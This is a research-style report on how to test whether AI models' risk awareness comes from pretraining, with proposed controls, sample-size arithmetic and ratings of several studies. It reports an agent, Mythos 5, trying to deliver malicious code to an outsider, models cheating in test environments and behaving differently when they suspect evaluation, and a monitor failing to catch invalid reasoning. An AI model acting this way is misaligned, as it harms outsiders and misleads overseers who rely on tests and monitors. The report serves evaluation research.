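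Advocates of pretraining could reply that a model with deeper habits of caution would have applied them to the unfamiliar task too. The incident doesn't show whether they are right, and the existing evidence that safety lasts through later training supports them only weakly. SafeLM's safety lasted through fine-tuning on school mathematics, which gives a model no reason to harm anyone. The investigators suspect that training which favours completing tasks contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour. Safety learned in pretraining would have to last through that kind of training too, which is a much harder test than fine-tuning on mathematics.

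Later models behaved better, but it is unclear why. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges in which they could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The rates for three Anthropic models were 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5. If better post-training caused the drop, developers can correct this kind of failure without redoing pretraining.

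But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or this suspicion explains the improvement. AISI says its data can't separate the two. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain. The model stated in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real environment.

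A low attack rate alone is also weak evidence of caution. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but it gave practical obstacles as its main reason for stopping. Opus 5 mostly stopped because the attack was harmful or outside its task. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's attitude could get past the obstacles.

### Asking before the agent acts

Since Mythos 5 often gave the right answer when asked, a designer could build the question into the agent. Before any action with serious consequences, the software would give the facts to a separate copy of the model, ask whether the action would harm anyone, and block it if the answer was yes. This would be an architectural change that uses recognition the model already has. Yuan and colleagues propose a similar method for warnings, in which a model suggests possible risks and then checks each one against the scene.

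The second copy would need to judge the evidence for itself. As the task went on in Järviniemi's replays, Mythos 5 became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. A copy that received only the agent's account of events could make the same mistake. Anthropic's monitor had a related problem in a separate incident involving Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues say it probably wouldn't have flagged the behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made its actions look justified.

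The check would also have to allow harmless actions. In its replay, AISI asked the models about a harmful attack, so the results can't show how often the models would object to something safe. Doubao's answers about sport suggest that false alarms could be a serious problem, since the word "danger" was enough to make it flag most of the safe clips. A household robot with the same tendency might refuse to reach over the stove, even to turn off the burner.

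## What evidence would show that risk awareness is built in

A tester who only asked Mythos 5 whether its attack would hurt a real person would have rated it well. Showing that risk awareness is built in is even harder than showing that a model has it, because the claim also covers where the awareness came from. Five tests would together make a good case. A model can pass any of them for the wrong reason, so each needs a control, a comparison that rules that reason out.

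### Behaviour of the base model

If risk awareness comes from pretraining, a model should show it before post-training begins. A base model only continues text, so a tester could compare how it continues two accounts of a kitchen that differ in one detail. In one, a cook leaves a pan of oil on a lit burner to answer the phone. In the other, the burner is off. If the model gives a 12% chance to a continuation that mentions danger when the burner is lit and 3% when it is off, the state of the burner has changed its prediction.

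A model that predicts a fire after reading about an unattended pan may only be following the conventions of stories, since writers seldom mention such a pan unless a fire is coming. The tester can rule this out by mentioning the unattended pan in a dull inventory of the room, where nothing marks it as important. To show that particular safety documents made the difference, the tester also needs a base model trained on the same amount of text without them.

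The format of a test can also give a base model help it would not normally have. Tice and colleagues gave their models multiple-choice practice, which is fair when comparing those models with each other but makes their scores a poor guide to what ordinary pretraining produces.

### Hazards left out of the safety data

A model that has read thousands of warnings about hot oil may have learned only about hot oil. A developer could test for this by filling the safety data with warnings about fire, falls and electric shock, leaving out every warning about poisoning, and later showing the model someone mixing bleach with an acidic cleaner. The rest of the pretraining text would still contain the chemistry, so to pass, the model would have to connect that knowledge with a habit it had learned from other hazards.

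Ordinary web text also contains warnings about bleach, so the developer needs to train a second model on the same web text without the safety data and measure how often its output includes warnings. The new cases should also have different authors and formats from the training examples.

Results on held-out cases can show whether an effect is broad or narrow. In Tice's experiments, documents about misaligned AIs made base models worse only on the questions that matched those documents. Documents about aligned AIs also helped on the textbook questions, so the models evidently learned something broader from them.

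### Noticing without a hint

Models often recognise dangers that they don't mention, so this test needs an unrelated task and no reference to safety. For example, a user shows the model the kitchen and asks where the salt is.

A model could pass a test made up only of dangerous kitchens by warning about every kitchen, so the test also needs a matching set of safe ones. A simple score is the percentage of dangerous scenes in which the model warns minus the percentage of safe scenes in which it warns. A model that warns in 80% of dangerous kitchens and 70% of safe ones scores 10 points. One that warns in 50% and 5% scores 45, and would be a much better assistant even though it misses more of the dangers. The safe scenes must look as much like the dangerous ones as possible. If only the dangerous scenes contained stoves, for example, a model could score well by warning whenever it saw a stove.

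### Changing the internal signal

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so researchers have to alter the signal the probe finds and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They could run the model on the kitchen with the lit burner, record the activations that seem to represent danger, and copy them into a run on the kitchen with the burner off. If the model uses this signal, it should warn about the unlit burner. Removing the signal from the run with the lit burner should stop the warning.

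Any large change to the activations can disrupt a model, and the copied activations might encode a general sense of alarm. Researchers can check for both problems by making a random change of the same size, copying an unrelated detail such as the colour of the pan, and confirming that the model still finds the salt.

This method can also test where the awareness came from. Researchers would locate the signal in the base model, then remove it from the finished assistant. If the warnings stopped, that would show the assistant's caution depends on something pretraining produced. Weng and colleagues came closest to this test when they traced information about harmfulness through the network to refusal, but they used harmful requests, not scenes.

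### Durability under further training

The last test is to fine-tune the model on harmless data and repeat the other tests. A model may pass because the fine-tuning was too light to change much. Sam and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned their models with only one pass through a set of school mathematics problems. A model may also seem safe because fine-tuning has damaged its ability to write usable instructions of any kind.

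To rule out these explanations, researchers should give every model the same fine-tuning, in several amounts, and check that each model has learned the new task and still helps with harmless requests. They should also report how much of the original safety gain remains, because a model that starts with almost no failures can lose much of that gain before anyone notices.

A harder test than school mathematics would be to reward a simulated robot for laying the table quickly in kitchens where turning off a burner slows it down and no fire breaks out.

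### The same safety data at different stages

Passing all five tests would not show whether a model's developer needed to change the pretraining data. That requires an experiment that varies only when the safety data appear in training. Suppose a developer has a billion tokens of safety documents and conversations. For each version of the model, the developer reserves space for a billion tokens in pretraining and another billion in post-training, then fills any space not used for safety data with ordinary text.

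| Version | Pretraining slot | Post-training slot |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Ordinary text | Ordinary text |
| Pretraining only | Safety data | Ordinary text |
| Post-training only | Ordinary text | Safety data |
| Both | Half safety data, half ordinary text | Other half of the safety data, half ordinary text |

All four versions train on the same total number of tokens, and the three with safety data train on the same billion tokens of it. All four receive the same instruction tuning and, later, the same harmless fine-tuning. Comparing "pretraining only" with "post-training only" therefore measures the effect of the stage at which safety data is introduced. The base model of the "neither" version tests whether ordinary pretraining already produces risk awareness.

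The safety reflection study by Li and colleagues had these four versions, but not equal amounts of safety data at each stage.

Even with the same number of tokens, the stages can differ in their effect because developers often use a lower learning rate late in training, so each token changes the weights less. The experiment would therefore need to try more than one rate. Splitting the data in the "both" version could also leave too little at each stage to work. A fifth version with the full billion tokens at each stage would help, as long as the researchers compared it with versions that had two billion at one stage.

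### Adding a change of architecture

Researchers could also test a safety component by training each of the four versions with and without it, for a total of eight. The versions without it need a control component of equal size, because extra weights can improve a model whatever their purpose. Sun and colleagues compared their safety experts mainly with a fine-tuned model that had no extra weights. A better control would have the same number of extra experts and a router trained on a distinction unrelated to safety, such as questions about history versus questions about sport.

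The control model should also be trained on the labels used to train the safety component, perhaps as words in its training text. Otherwise the experiment may measure the benefit of the labels rather than that of the component.

Tests of a harm estimator outside the agent need another kind of control. If a guardrail that uses the estimator blocks a fifth of a robot's actions, the robot will probably cause less harm simply because it does less. Researchers could compare this guardrail with one that blocks a fifth of the actions at random. A useful estimator should prevent much more harm than random blocking for the same loss of work.

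### How many scenarios

Suppose one model notices 60% of hazards and another 70%. To detect this difference, researchers need enough scenarios that a real gap of this size would show up 80% of the time (80% power), while accepting a 5% chance of finding a gap when none exists. The number of scenarios for each condition is

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

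where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.6 and 0.7, this gives (1.322 + 0.563)² / 0.01, or about 356 scenarios. PaSBench, with 416, would be large enough, apart from its lack of safe scenes. A gap of 5 points, between 60% and 65%, would take about 1,470.

Showing both models the same scenarios can considerably reduce the number needed. If the models disagreed on only 20% of the scenarios, about 155 would be enough to detect the 10-point gap. Testing whether a safety component helps *more* after safety pretraining than without it requires about twice as many scenarios per condition, because it compares two differences.

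### Why many scenarios cannot replace repeated training runs

This calculation only shows whether two particular models differ. Even models trained on identical data will differ somewhat if their weights start from different random values or the documents come in a different order. Testing more scenarios measures each model more precisely, but it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

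Suppose detection rates vary between such runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 7 points (5 × √2), even if each is tested on a million scenarios. A gap of 10 points or more would appear by chance about 16% of the time. Detecting a true 10-point effect with 80% power would take about six runs per condition.

The four versions in the table use three different pretraining mixtures, since "neither" and "post-training only" can share a base model. Each of Tice's pretraining runs took about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chip-hours, so six runs of each mixture, or 18 in total, would take about 360,000 chip-hours at that size. A team could use much smaller models, or start all the versions from one existing base model and add the early safety data during midtraining. The second option takes less compute, but its result might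 hold only for that base model.

The main studies seem to have trained one model per condition. Tice's error bars show variation across eight prompt formats. Sam and colleagues report a spread over five random seeds, but those seeds almost certainly affect only text generation, because the results with SafeBeam, which has no randomness, show no spread. Li and colleagues describe pretraining one model for each setting in their invented medical world.

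Single runs can still reveal large effects. With a standard deviation of 5 points, Tice's gap between 45% and 9% would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But chance could easily produce the gap between 31% and 27% that remained after post-training between the model trained without text about AI and the one trained on text about misaligned AIs.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may show caution that it lacks elsewhere. This could bias even a well-designed comparison between models pretrained with and without safety data. Documents about AI safety may teach a model what safety tests look like, so the model trained on them might do better because it recognises more of the tests. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

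*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post, reports a test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so its good behaviour in obvious traps may not extend to normal work. peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls the results very tentative.

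OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied agents that met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task, and compared their decisions in evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations, which complicates the assumption that models behave better in tests. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective and naming an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

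These findings may be consistent, because the line that peralice added both announced the test and gave its purpose. A model might leave out the oil if it treats a kitchen picture as a test of finding objects, but mention everything if it treats the picture as a safety test. Test scores can therefore understate a model's awareness as well as overstate it.

As a control, researchers could randomly assign every version's trials to three conditions, in which the prompt describes the scene as a safety test, describes it as a test of something else, or gives no purpose. If the version with safety pretraining keeps its lead in all three, a difference in how well the versions recognise tests is unlikely to explain it.

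Another approach is to make the test look like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying recent conversations, with personal identifiers removed, and having a new model write the final reply. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of the replayed ones, and almost 100% of traditional evaluations. The method predicted how often 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour would occur after release, with a typical error of a factor of 1.5. For agents, a second model imitates the tools' responses. When that model had enough information about the original run, the simulated runs were almost impossible to tell from real ones.

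Researchers could search such conversations for hazards that users mention in passing, such as when someone asks for a recipe and adds that the oil has been heating for a while. Outsiders could try this with public conversations. When OpenAI used 100,000 of these instead of its own recent ones, the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. But the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, so rare dangers would still need staged tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits.

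Testers often read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it suspected a test, but this may become less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute's pre-deployment tests indicate that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected. Randomly varying the stated purpose has the advantage of not depending on the model's written reasoning.

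### Results that would count against built-in awareness

A tie between "pretraining only" and "post-training only" would most damage the case for safety pretraining. If the two performed equally well on held-out hazards, on noticing risks unprompted and after several kinds of fine-tuning, the training stage would not matter and developers could choose the cheaper one. A small experiment that found no difference would not establish a tie, because the result would have to be precise enough to rule out a useful difference.

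If the "neither" version did as well as the others, the model would have risk awareness, but the added safety data would be unnecessary. That would support the view that ordinary pretraining is enough.

Other results would count against awareness itself. A model might warn as often in safe kitchens as in dangerous ones, or no longer flag a hazard when the tester changes the wording. Its warnings might continue after researchers remove the supposed danger signal, which would mean the researchers had found the wrong signal or the warnings come from somewhere else. If a base model passed but lost the behaviour in ordinary instruction tuning, its awareness would have come from pretraining but would be of little use.

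### Rating the main studies

The table covers three studies that varied what models learned in pretraining about harm or about how an AI should behave. It leaves out PaSBench, which tests whether models notice risks unprompted, and the study by Weng and colleagues, which changed internal signals, because both used existing models and can't isolate the effect of a training stage. It also leaves out *Deep Ignorance*, which aimed to remove knowledge rather than create awareness, and SafeLM's original experiments, which used much the same data and tests as Sam's and would get similar ratings.

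| Test or control | Tice and colleagues | Sam and colleagues | Li and colleagues, on safety reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model behaviour | Partly: the models chose between written options, in a format they had practised | Yes: the base models continued the openings of harmful passages | Yes: reflections cut harmful continuations from 9.9% to 2.9% |
| Held-out hazards | Partly: the textbook questions were new, but had the same author and format | No: the safety data covered harmful web text without leaving out a type | Partly: pretraining omitted the harmful drug statements, but post-training taught refusals |
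| Unprompted noticing | No: every question spelled out the dilemma | No: the tests used harmful requests and passages | Partly: the model judges each passage unasked, but looks for harmful text, not physical danger |
| Changing internal signals | No: the experiments changed training text, not activations | No: the probes read activations without altering them | No: the tests concerned written verdicts, not activations |
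| Durability | Partly: much of the gain survived post-training and harmless fine-tuning, but not every later test | Partly: the only later training was one pass through school mathematics | No: protection after fine-tuning depended on the company's precautions |
| Equal safety data at each stage | No: 5.5 billion tokens throughout training, against 0.5 billion in the short late stage | No: a later start meant less safety text | No: pretraining contained far more verdicts than post-training |
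| Repeated training runs | No: the error bars cover prompt formats | Apparently not: the five seeds seem to vary only text generation | Apparently not: the study describes one model per setting |
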